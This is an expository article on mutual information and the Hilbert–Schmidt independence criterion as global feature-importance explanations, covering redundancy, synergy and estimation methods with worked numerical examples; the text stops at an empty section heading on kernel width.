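# Mutual information and HSIC as global explanations of a model, and whether they detect redundant features

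## What does it mean to explain a model by measuring dependence?

A machine-learning model takes a set of input variables, called features, and returns an output such as a price, a probability or a class name. Many models, especially neural networks, combine so many internal quantities that nobody can see directly which features matter. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develop methods for finding out. Some methods explain one prediction, such as a bank model's refusal of a particular loan. Others produce a global explanation, which gives each feature one score for the model's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that global importance can be interpreted in many ways.

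In one interpretation, which comes from statistics, the analyst treats each feature and the output as random variables and measures how strongly the two depend on each other. A dependence measure is zero when two variables are independent and positive when they are not. Two such measures are mutual information (MI), from Claude Shannon's information theory, and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of observations for similarity. Both work without access to the model's internals and detect curved relationships that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses. Each score uses only one feature and the output, so it is not obvious how the score should change when two features are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information.

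### The recipe and its three choices

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a large number of inputs $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$.
2. Run the model on each input and record its output $Q$.
3. For each feature, compute $D(X_i, Q)$, where $D$ is a dependence measure.
4. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.

Ranking features by score is older than XAI. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) calls this "variable ranking" and attributes its popularity to the fact that it is simple, works well in practice and takes little computation, since it only requires scoring each variable and sorting the scores. Covert and colleagues class such scores as measures of a feature's standalone predictive power, because each calculation uses only one feature.

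Suppose an electricity company has a model that forecasts daily demand. Its data table lists outdoor temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the model uses only the Celsius column. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of units as an example of redundancy and holds that the repetition should not change which factor counts as important. Since $F = 1.8C + 32$, anyone who knows one column knows the other, so the forecast depends statistically on Fahrenheit exactly as much as on Celsius. MI does not change when the units are converted, so it ranks the two columns equally.

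Anyone who follows the recipe has to make three choices, one of which is the target. The steps above score dependence on the output $Q$, but an analyst can instead use the true label $Y$ (here, the demand that the company measured). The scores then describe the data and don't involve the model. *A New Technique for AI Explainability using Feature Association Map* (2026) uses $Y$ and defines a feature's relevance as its MI with the target variable. In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) use the model's output and keep it strictly separate from the ground truth. If a broken model returns the same forecast every day, for example, $Q$ is independent of every feature and all scores against $Q$ are zero, but temperature still predicts $Y$ as well as before.

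The scores also depend on how the analyst chooses the inputs. Drawing them from the data preserves its correlations, so Celsius and Fahrenheit readings always agree. Independent perturbation, which samples or masks each feature without regard to the others, produces impossible rows, such as 30 °C next to 20 °F. The model still returns a forecast for these rows, but the resulting scores measure dependence under a different input distribution.

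The remaining choice is the measure $D$. The simplest candidate is squared correlation, the share of variance that a straight line through one feature can explain. In the electricity example, demand rises in cold weather, when people heat their homes, and in hot weather, when they cool them. If the two effects balance, the correlation is zero even though temperature largely determines demand. MI detects this dependence, and so does HSIC with a suitable kernel (the function that defines how similar two values are). But MI and HSIC weight kinds of dependence differently, so two analysts who agree on the target and inputs can still rank the features differently.

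### Independence, redundancy and synergy

A feature $X_i$ and the output $Q$ are independent if learning $X_i$ leaves the distribution of $Q$ unchanged, that is, if $P(Q \mid X_i) = P(Q)$. Otherwise they are marginally dependent, where "marginally" means that all other features are ignored. Conditional dependence is dependence when certain other features are already known. For example, $Q$ depends on $X_j$ conditionally on $X_i$ if $P(Q \mid X_i, X_j)$ differs from $P(Q \mid X_i)$.

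*Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as marginally null if its mutual information with the response is zero, and conditionally null if its conditional mutual information with the response, given all the other features, is zero. Neither property implies the other, as two counterexamples in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) show. The *Guide* adds that independence given one set of features does not imply independence given another, and that no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association. If that is right, a marginal score cannot also test for redundancy, however well we estimate it.

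Redundancy is a conditional notion. $X_j$ is redundant given $X_i$ when $Q$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_i$:

$$P(Q \mid X_i, X_j) = P(Q \mid X_i).$$

A column of pure noise also passes this test, so the interesting case is a feature that is marginally dependent on the output but adds nothing once the other features are known. For example, a temperature in Fahrenheit adds nothing once the same temperature in Celsius is known. The two features are duplicates, identical except for their units, so each is redundant given the other.

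With a proxy, which is a noisy copy or a correlated stand-in, it usually runs one way. Say the model uses an accurate thermometer $A$, and the table also holds readings from a cheap thermometer $B$ that equal $A$ plus random error. Given $A$, the cheap reading adds nothing about the forecast. Given $B$, the accurate reading still adds a good deal. Sengupta and colleagues write the passage from unrelated feature to duplicate as a formula,

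$$X_j = \alpha X_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, Z,$$

where $Z$ is independent noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the features have nothing in common, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the proxy turns into a copy.

The choice of target can reverse which feature is redundant. Suppose real demand follows the accurate thermometer, $A$, but the model relies on the cheap one, $B$. Then $B$ is redundant given $A$ for predicting the label, while $A$ is redundant given $B$ for predicting the model's output. A claim that a feature is redundant is therefore incomplete unless it names the target and the features already known.

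Two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ can be strongly correlated without either being redundant, because redundancy depends on what they contribute to the output $Q$. Correlation is therefore an imperfect stand-in for redundancy, although people often use it as one. For example, a model of heat loss might return the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, $Q = X_1 - X_2$. If both temperatures have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of $Q$ is $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$ and its covariance with $X_1$ is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so the squared correlation between $X_1$ and $Q$ is $0.1^2 / 0.2 = 0.05$. Each feature alone explains 5% of the variance in the output, but the two together determine it completely, so neither is redundant.

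Guyon and Elisseeff make the same point with constructed classification problems. In the first, two classes have their centres at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, and within each class the two variables vary independently with standard deviation 1. Across the whole data set the variables are correlated, because both shift with the class. But their average separates the classes better than either alone, since averaging cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Next they stretch the clouds of points along the line that joins the centres and flatten them across it. In the limit the variables are perfectly correlated, and one separates the classes as well as both. When they stretch the clouds in the perpendicular direction instead, the variables become anti-correlated but complement each other so well that they separate the classes perfectly.

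In all three problems, each variable on its own has the same distribution within each class. Any score of the form $D(X_i, Y)$ is therefore the same in all three, although redundancy ranges from complete to none. Only perfect correlation guarantees that a feature is redundant, because a feature that is an exact function of another cannot add information to it.

Synergy, the opposite of redundancy, is information about the output that features give together but none of them gives alone. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when the switches are in different positions. Seeing one switch leaves even odds on whether the lamp is on, and it takes both to know. *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning* (Battiti, 1994) works through this function, called exclusive-or. Each input has zero correlation with the output, but the pair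 carries one bit of information, which removes all uncertainty about the output. MI and HSIC do no better than correlation on the single switches, because each switch is independent of the lamp, so a ranking by marginal scores would put both at the bottom.

### Two meanings of tracking redundancy

A claim that a score "tracks" or "handles" redundant features can mean two different things. It can mean that a feature's score falls when other features already supply its information, or that the method reports which features are redundant with each other.

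Suppose the demand model now returns the sum of temperature and wind speed, which are independent and on a common scale with equal variance. The table has columns for Celsius, Fahrenheit and wind. Each column has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the output, so the scores don't show that the two temperature columns are related to each other and not to wind. A method that lowers the score of a redundant feature might return 0.5, 0, 0.5. These scores show that the Fahrenheit column is dispensable, but not which other column makes it so. Another method might leave all three scores at 0.5 and add a note that Celsius and Fahrenheit carry the same information about the output. A table of dependence between every pair of features does not provide the same information as that note, for the reason the heat-loss model illustrates.

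Whether a feature's score should fall when another feature carries the same information depends on what the score is for. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) distinguishes explaining data from selecting features. A method for explaining data counts all the information a feature shares with the target, even if it is also available elsewhere, while a method for selecting features excludes the repeated information. An engineer deciding which sensors to remove wants the repeated information excluded. A manager asking whether temperature matters to demand wants it counted, because excluding it could give both temperature columns a score of zero. Covert and colleagues note that an ablation study, which retrains the model without one feature at a time, would find two perfectly correlated features unimportant.

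The field's vocabulary does little to distinguish the meanings. In their work on reliability, Sengupta and colleagues count MI and HSIC among "dependence-aware methods". In *MCIR*, the same five researchers say that both may spread importance across redundant features and so obscure which of them holds unique information. Both descriptions can be true, because a method can measure dependence between a feature and the output without accounting for dependence among the features.

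### Where the practice comes from

The practice has two origins, which treated redundancy in opposite ways. One is feature selection, which aims to build a good predictor from fewer inputs. Battiti wanted to choose inputs for a neural network before training it, so he computed the MI between each candidate feature and the class label. His algorithm first picks the feature with the highest MI. At each later step, it subtracts from a candidate's score a penalty for its MI with the features already chosen, so a near-copy of a chosen feature drops down the list. He acknowledged that adding up pairwise terms is a heuristic. He also wrote that the analysis gives the developer a "useful diagnosis" of relevance and mutual dependencies, which is close to what people later wanted from an explanation.

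By 2003 the problem had grown. Guyon and Elisseeff describe gene-expression studies with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and usually fewer than 100 patients. With that many variables, the practical option was often a filter, their term for a selection step that runs before the predictor and independently of it. They report the common criticism that ranking variables leads to a redundant subset. They also distinguish relevance from usefulness, because a good subset may leave out many relevant variables whose information is already provided by others.

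Global sensitivity analysis is the other parent. Engineers and environmental scientists use it to study how the output of a simulation responds when all of its inputs vary at once, and Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, date its beginnings to the 1970s and 1980s. Its standard tools, the Sobol' indices, divide up the variance of the output. Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, objected that variance is a poor summary of a distribution and that such indices do not extend easily to outputs with several components. He proposed to compare the distribution of the output with its distribution after fixing one input, and to average the difference over the values of that input:

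$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\big[d(Q,\; Q \mid X_i)\big].$$

If $d$ is the squared difference between the two means, $S_i$ is the unnormalised first-order Sobol' index. If $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, $S_i$ is the mutual information. He then turned to HSIC as a further index. The journal version appeared in 2015.

Sensitivity analysts usually assume that the inputs are independent, which removes the problem of redundancy. If $X_j$ is independent of $X_i$ and gives no information about the output beyond what $X_i$ gives, then $X_j$ is independent of the output. Every redundant input is therefore also irrelevant and scores zero. Da Veiga noted that feature selection, unlike his setting, has to filter out highly dependent inputs, and that marginal scores do not eliminate redundant variables. He left correlated inputs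 to later work. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) construct HSIC indices for models with such inputs in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*.

XAI researchers have used both mutual information (MI) and HSIC. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a selector to pick, for each input, the features with the highest MI with the model's response. In *Local and Global Interpretability using Mutual Information in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Islam, Ahmed and Begum (2021) combined MI with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to explain a classifier of drivers' mental workload from brain recordings. HSIC came to XAI through sensitivity analysis. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) randomly mask patches of an image, each independently of the others, and run the model on every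 masked version. They then score each patch by the HSIC between its on-off variable and the output. Their explanation is local because it concerns one image, and independent masking keeps correlation between patches out of the calculation.

The global explanations in *MCIR* combine the two traditions. Sengupta and colleagues use the model's output as the target, as in sensitivity analysis, and estimate the scores from correlated observed data, as in feature selection. They include MI and HSIC as baselines, without Battiti's penalty or Da Veiga's independent inputs.

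## What does mutual information measure, and how is it estimated?

The mutual information between a feature and a model's output is the average amount by which learning the feature reduces uncertainty about the output. Information theory measures uncertainty through surprise. If an outcome has probability $p$, the surprise at seeing it is $-\log_2 p$, which is zero for a certain event and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise:

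$$H(Q) = -\sum_q p(q)\log_2 p(q).$$

Mutual information is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* (Ince, Giordano and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the bit with a fair die, whose entropy is $\log_2 6$ bits. Learning that the roll was even leaves three equally likely values, with entropy $\log_2 3$ bits. The entropy falls by exactly 1 bit because the number of possible values has halved.

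MI is the same subtraction, averaged over all values of the feature:

$$I(X_i;Q) = H(Q) - H(Q \mid X_i) = \sum_{x,q} p(x,q)\,\log\frac{p(x,q)}{p(x)\,p(q)}.$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the pair and the product of its marginal distributions. The product is the distribution the pair would have if the variables were independent but each kept its own distribution. For continuous variables, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

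Suppose the electricity company sorts days into cold and mild, and forecasts into high and low, with these probabilities:

| | High forecast | Low forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mild day | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the forecast and the kind of day were independent, every cell would be $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The two cells with 0.4 each contribute $0.4\log_2(0.4/0.25) = 0.271$ bits, and the two with 0.1 each contribute $0.1\log_2(0.1/0.25) = -0.132$ bits. The total is 0.278 bits, which is never negative for any table even though single cells can contribute negative amounts. Calculating with entropy gives the same answer, since the forecast's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits once we know the kind of day.

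### Properties that affect a ranking

MI is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so it detects dependence of any shape, including the response to both cold and heat that correlation misses. If a quarter of days are cold, half are mild and a quarter are hot, and the forecast is high on cold and hot days and low on mild ones, the MI is 1 bit, which is the forecast's entire entropy. But MI has no sign, so you can't tell from a score whether the output rises or falls with the feature.

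Any invertible transformation of the feature or the output, such as a change of units, leaves MI unchanged. The features of a house-price model therefore get the same scores whether the model returns the price or its logarithm. A transformation that merges values, such as rounding, can lower MI but cannot raise it, a rule known as the data processing inequality.

MI has no fixed upper limit. If one of the variables is discrete, MI cannot exceed that variable's entropy, so a yes/no feature can score at most 1 bit however heavily the model relies on it, while a continuous feature can score several. Sengupta and colleagues note that neither MI nor HSIC has a universal scale from 0 to 1.

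When the feature and the output are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, there is a closed formula:

$$I(X_i;Q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2) \text{ nats}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives an MI of 0.14 nats, 0.9 gives 0.83 and 0.99 gives 1.96, and MI grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. In the earlier model that adds temperature and wind, each input has $\rho^2 = 0.5$ with the output, so its MI with the output is exactly half a bit if both inputs are Gaussian.

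### Three ways to estimate it

In practice the joint distribution is unknown, and the analyst has $N$ pairs of a feature value and an output. The model produces the outputs, so the rows need no labels and $N$ can often be large.

The oldest method is counting. The analyst divides the ranges of the feature and the output into bins, counts the pairs in each cell, divides each count by $N$ and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula, as in the table above. This takes one pass through the data. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of points. Ince and colleagues prefer equal numbers for roughly normal data because equal widths leave the outer bins almost empty.

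Binning makes two errors, and they pull in opposite directions. Rounding values into bins discards information, which lowers the result. Using frequencies from a finite sample raises it, because chance produces uneven counts even between independent variables. When the variables are independent, the expected excess is roughly

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

for $a$ bins on one side and $b$ on the other. Subtracting it is the Miller–Madow correction. Without the correction, the excess can distort a ranking, because it depends on the number of bins. Take 5,000 rows, an output in ten bins and two features that are pure noise. A weekend flag with two values would score about 0.001 bits on average, but a district code with 50 values would score about 0.064. An analyst can check for this by shuffling the outputs among the rows and computing the scores again, since shuffling destroys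 any real dependence and leaves the excess in place.

Finer bins reduce the rounding error but need more data. The estimate converges to the true MI if $N$ grows first and the bins shrink afterwards. MI is harder to estimate for groups of features, because each added variable multiplies the number of cells. With ten bins each, five features and an output make a million cells.

In *Estimating Mutual Information*, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) replaced fixed bins with neighbourhoods that shrink where data are dense. Their first estimator is usually called KSG.

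1. For one point $(x, q)$, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their gap in $x$ and their gap in $q$.
2. Count $n_x$, the number of other points whose $x$ lies strictly within that distance, whatever their $q$. Count $n_q$ in the same way.
3. Repeat for every point and average:

$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_q+1) \big\rangle.$$

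Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. With $N = 1000$ and $k = 4$, if the two variables were independent, each strip would hold about 63 points, since $63 \times 63$ is close to $4 \times 1000$, and the terms would roughly cancel. If they are dependent, points with a similar $x$ also tend to have a similar $q$, so the strips hold few points beyond the neighbours. A point with 20 in each strip contributes 2.1 nats.

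Kraskov and colleagues avoided estimating the three entropies in $H(X_i) + H(Q) - H(X_i,Q)$ separately, because each estimate would use a different distance scale and the errors would not cancel. Their estimator still has some bias, because its derivation treats the density as constant within each neighbourhood. This bias typically grows with $k/N$, whereas random error grows as $k$ shrinks, so they suggest a $k$ of 2 to 4. In their simulations, the estimator showed no bias for independent variables, which they conjectured was true in general but could not prove. If the conjecture is true, irrelevant features score around zero, sometimes slightly below, without the correction that binning needs.

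Comparing every pair of points takes on the order of $N^2$ steps, though searching on a grid brings this close to $N$ for two single variables. Repeated values distort the counts, but adding noise of about $10^{-10}$ breaks the ties. In the paper's tests, the method failed on one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after taking logarithms. Taking logarithms doesn't change the true MI, but it can change the estimate.

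The third method, the Gaussian copula estimator of Ince and colleagues, applies the closed formula to data that need not be Gaussian. (A copula is the part of a joint distribution that remains after removing the two marginals.) The analyst ranks the values of each variable, divides the ranks by $N+1$ and converts them to the corresponding values of a standard normal distribution. The estimate is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of the converted values. The method needs little computation beyond sorting, has no setting to tune and resists outliers. A related version handles discrete outputs such as class labels.

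The result is a lower bound on the true MI, apart from a small sampling bias that a known correction largely removes. This bound depends on the conversion step. Kraskov and colleagues claimed in 2004 that the formula gives a lower bound whatever the marginal distributions, but Foster and Grassberger retracted the claim with a counterexample in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010). For example, a sensor and an output might stay at one fixed pair of values 99% of the time and otherwise fall in a small round cluster somewhere else. As the cluster tightens, the correlation approaches 1 and the formula grows without limit, but the true MI never exceeds 0.08 bits, the entropy of whether the pair is in the cluster.

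A lower bound can also be far too low. The copula estimator mostly measures whether the output rises or falls with the feature, so a symmetric U-shaped dependence gives a value near zero. Foster and Grassberger found dependence that a rank-based measure missed in real data when they compared the cancer gene BCL6 with 12,599 other genes over 336 conditions. Two genes had rank correlations with BCL6 below 0.1 in absolute value, but nearest-neighbour estimates of their MI with BCL6 exceeded 0.3 nats. A Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.1 has an MI of 0.005 nats. Plots of the two pairs suggested that the data mixed two cell populations with different properties.

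### Benchmarks and sampling limits

Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, state that it can be proved that no estimator is good in all cases. They extend KSG with error bars and a check for bias on the data at hand. Most newer estimators use neural networks. Many of these train a network to distinguish real pairs of values from randomly matched ones, and estimate mutual information from how well it succeeds.

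*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) compared nearest-neighbour methods with these classifier-based estimators and with generative ones, which model the data distribution itself. It found "no universal winner". In one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the classifier-based ones, especially at high MI, and needed much less computation. KSG did best with $k = 1$, below the range that its inventors suggest. Among the six distributions in that comparison, its average error was largest for a continuous variable paired with its own rounded version, so KSG may be inaccurate for models that return only a few distinct values. Generative estimators performed best in high dimensions and at high MI, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate MI.

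KSG fails in high dimensions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tests it on 500-dimensional data with a true MI of 4 bits. KSG's estimates do not approach 4 bits even when extrapolated to unlimited data, while neural estimators come close. *MIST* (2025) reports that about 500 samples are too few for KSG to reach some accuracy targets. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), a new neural estimator gives the estimates closest to the true MI on Gaussian data, digit images and text embeddings with 2 to 10 bits of MI. The last two papers evaluate methods they introduce, so their margins should be treated with some caution. The evidence still favours KSG for one numerical feature and one numerical output, which is the usual case in a global explanation, but it favours neural estimators for an image region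 or a long output vector.

There is also a limit that applies to every method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that computes a number $B$ from $N$ samples and guarantees, for every possible distribution, that the true MI is at least $B$ with probability 0.99. They prove that for $N \ge 50$, with probability at least 0.96,

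$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The reason is that a small sample is not enough to tell large entropies apart. A thousand draws from a list of 100 million equally likely values will almost always contain no repeats, and so will a thousand draws from a far longer list. The entropy of the first list is only 18.4 nats. Since the two samples look alike, a lower bound on entropy computed from the sample cannot exceed 18.4 nats if it has to hold for both lists.

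For 1,000 samples, the theorem's limit is 18.8 nats (27 bits). Most scores for single features are far smaller, so the limit seldom affects them. The theorem also applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distribution. An estimator can return larger values if it makes assumptions about the distribution, as the Gaussian formula does, or if it doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

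KSG estimates have a lower ceiling, which Gorle and Weissman (2026) give as $\psi(N) - \psi(k+1)$ in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*. For 1,000 samples and $k = 3$, it is 5.7 nats. They studied a Gaussian output that becomes nearly identical to its input and found that accuracy depends on how $N$ compares with $e^{I}$, where $I$ is the true MI in nats. If $N$ and $e^{I}$ grow in proportion, the random error vanishes but a fixed bias remains. Their experiments show substantial bias even when the true MI is below the ceiling. For a Gaussian pair, 5.7 nats corresponds to a correlation above 0.9999, so the problem arises only for a feature that almost determines the output.

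### Infinite information in deterministic models

Most trained models return the same output for the same input row, so their inputs together determine the output. If the output is also continuously distributed, the MI between all the inputs and the output is infinite.

This follows from a fact that McAllester and Stratos use in their proof. The MI of continuous variables is the largest value, or the limit of the values, that any binning of them can produce. If we divide the output into $m$ equally likely bins, the inputs determine which bin the output falls in, so they carry all $\log_2 m$ bits of information about the bin. We can make $m$ as large as we like, so the MI has no upper limit. The argument doesn't depend on what the model computes. A sum of two inputs and a network with a billion parameters both have infinite total information, so we learn nothing about either model from the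 total.

A single feature can still have a finite score, because the other features act as noise. If a model outputs the sum of temperature and wind, each input alone shares half a bit with the output, but the two together share infinitely many. The remaining information appears only when one input is already known, and conditional mutual information measures it.

Single-feature scores can be infinite, however. If the forecast depends on temperature alone, temperature has infinite MI with it, and so does any invertible conversion of temperature, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. MI can also be infinite when the forecast depends on temperature alone for only part of the data. Suppose that below −10 °C the model ignores every input except temperature, and its forecast varies continuously with temperature. On those days the (temperature, forecast) pairs lie on a curve. The joint distribution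 gives the curve a positive probability and the product of the marginals gives it none, so the divergence between them is infinite even if such days are rare.

Binning makes the total finite, but the analyst's choice of bins then determines its value. Foresti and colleagues include a case in their benchmark where one variable is a rounded version of the other, so the MI between them equals the entropy of the rounded one. For any deterministic model with a continuous output, the total is therefore 3.32 bits with ten equally filled output bins and 6.64 bits with a hundred.

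Adding noise to the output has the same effect. For the Gaussian sum, the total is 3.33 bits when the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the output's, and 6.64 bits when it is a hundredth. The score for temperature alone rises only from 0.493 to 0.500 bits, so its share of the total falls from 15% to under 8%, although the model is the same. Any score that divides by the information in a block of features is therefore arbitrary when that block determines the output.

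An estimator may return an ordinary-looking number when the true mutual information is infinite, as it is between temperature and a forecast that is a symmetric U-shaped function of temperature alone. With 1,000 rows, dividing the output into ten bins gives at most 3.32 bits, KSG with $k = 3$ and a little noise to break ties gives at most 8.2 bits, and the Gaussian copula gives a value near zero. With 10,000 rows, the KSG maximum rises to 11.5 bits, even though the model hasn't changed.

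The problem does not arise for models with discrete outputs. A decision tree with 64 leaves can return at most 64 values, so its inputs carry at most 6 bits about its output. The inputs of a two-class classifier carry at most 1 bit about its predicted label, but usually infinitely many bits about its predicted probabilities.

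## What does HSIC measure, and how is it estimated?

HSIC adds up the squared covariances between many functions of a feature and many functions of the output. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced it in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. Ordinary covariance uses the two variables without transforming them, so it can miss a curved relationship. For example, if three rows have feature values $x = (-1, 0, 1)$ and outputs $q = x^2 = (1, 0, 1)$, the covariance of $x$ and $q$ is zero, but the covariance of $x^2$ and $q$ is positive.

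$X_i$ and $Q$ are independent exactly when $f(X_i)$ and $g(Q)$ have zero covariance for every pair of bounded continuous functions $f$ and $g$. Nobody can check every pair, and the analyst rarely knows in advance which pair will reveal a dependence. Kernels make it possible to cover a very large family of functions in one calculation.

### From a kernel to a single number

A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the similarity of two values. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

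$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. If we hold $x'$ fixed, the kernel is a bump centred on $x'$. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, form a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A kernel $l(q,q')$ does the same for the output.

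The cross-covariance operator $C$ collects the covariances between the two spaces. For any function $f$ of the feature and $g$ of the output, it satisfies

$$\langle f, C g\rangle = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X_i), g(Q)\big).$$

It works like a covariance matrix with infinitely many rows and columns. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are orthonormal bases of the two spaces, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the covariance of $u_a(X_i)$ and $v_b(Q)$. HSIC is the sum of the squared entries, which is the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm of the operator:

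$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X_i,Q) = \|C\|_{HS}^2 = \sum_{a,b} \mathrm{Cov}\big(u_a(X_i), v_b(Q)\big)^2.$$

With the linear kernels $xx'$ and $qq'$, each space contains only straight lines through the origin, so the matrix has one entry and HSIC is the squared covariance. With Gaussian kernels the sum is infinite, but it reduces to averages of similarities:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X_i,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X_i,X_i')\,l(Q,Q')] + \mathbb{E}[k(X_i,X_i')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(Q,Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[k(X_i,X_i')\mid X_i]\;\mathbb{E}[l(Q,Q')\mid Q]\big].$$

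Here $(X_i', Q')$ is a second row, drawn independently of the first.

The same formula also gives the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the joint distribution of the feature and the output and the product of their marginals, the two distributions that MI compares. The maximum mean discrepancy represents each distribution by the average of its bumps and measures the distance between the two averages. To see why the formula gives this squared distance, call a row with its own output "real" and a row with an output from elsewhere in the data "mismatched". A squared distance $\|a-b\|^2$ expands into $a\cdot a + b\cdot b - 2\,a\cdot b$. In the formula above, the three dot products are the average similarity of two real rows, of two mismatched rows, and of a real row with a mismatched one.

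MI depends on the ratio of the two distributions, while HSIC depends on their difference, smoothed by the kernel. HSIC therefore stays finite when the output is an exact function of the feature, whereas MI between continuous variables is infinite in that case. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC cannot exceed 1.

### The estimator, worked on three rows

From $N$ rows, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(N-1)^2}.$$

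- $K$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of similarities between feature values, with entries $K_{ab} = k(x_a, x_b)$.
- $L$ is the corresponding matrix for the outputs, with entries $L_{ab} = l(q_a, q_b)$.
- $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ is the centring matrix, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by $H$ on both sides makes every row and column of a matrix sum to zero.
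- $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

In practice, a program centres $K$ and $L$, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is large when pairs of rows with similar feature values also have similar outputs.

For $x = (-1,0,1)$ and $q = (1,0,1)$, with Gaussian kernels of width 1, values one unit apart have similarity $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$ and values two units apart have $e^{-2} = 0.135$:

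$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 0.135\\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.607\\ 0.135 & 0.607 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 1\\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.607\\ 1 & 0.607 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Centring gives

$$HKH = \begin{pmatrix} 0.472 & -0.079 & -0.393\\ -0.079 & 0.158 & -0.079\\ -0.393 & -0.079 & 0.472\end{pmatrix},\qquad
HLH = \begin{pmatrix} 0.087 & -0.175 & 0.087\\ -0.175 & 0.350 & -0.175\\ 0.087 & -0.175 & 0.087\end{pmatrix}.$$

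The nine products add up to 0.124, and dividing by $(3-1)^2 = 4$ gives 0.031. Da Veiga divides by $N^2 = 9$ instead, which gives 0.014. The two versions agree closely for large samples, but for small ones, programs that use different divisors can return noticeably different values for the same data.

### Testing whether a score differs from zero

Like binned MI, this estimate is positive on average even when the variables are independent. The expected excess is roughly $(1-\bar k)(1-\bar l)/N$, where $\bar k$ and $\bar l$ are the average similarities between two different rows. For two independent standard normal variables, kernels of width 1 and 50 rows, the excess is about 0.0036. A Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.2 has a true HSIC of 0.0015, so the estimate for independent variables can be higher than the true HSIC of a weakly dependent pair.

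The shuffling check for binned MI also works for HSIC. A permutation test repeats the shuffle many times, for example 1,000, and computes HSIC after each one. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the original score.

In the three-row example, shuffling the outputs into $(0,1,1)$ or $(1,1,0)$ gives an HSIC of 0.093, because the output then tends to rise or fall as the feature increases. The original order gives 0.031, the lowest value of any arrangement. These three rows therefore provide no evidence of dependence, even though $q = x^2$.

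Shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of $L$, so the program computes the kernels once. De Lozzo and Marrel (2014), in *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis*, use a similar test that draws the outputs with replacement and reuses each redrawn set for every feature. They recommend resampling for small samples. For large samples, they use a faster test from Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, which approximates the distribution of chance scores with a gamma distribution. That approximation can be poor in the upper tail, which determines small p-values, so for medium-sized samples they prefer to simulate the limiting distribution from the eigenvalues of the centred matrices.

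These p-values don't measure importance. With enough rows, even a trivial dependence gets a tiny p-value, so the test is better for discarding features than for ranking them.

### How the kernel and its width matter

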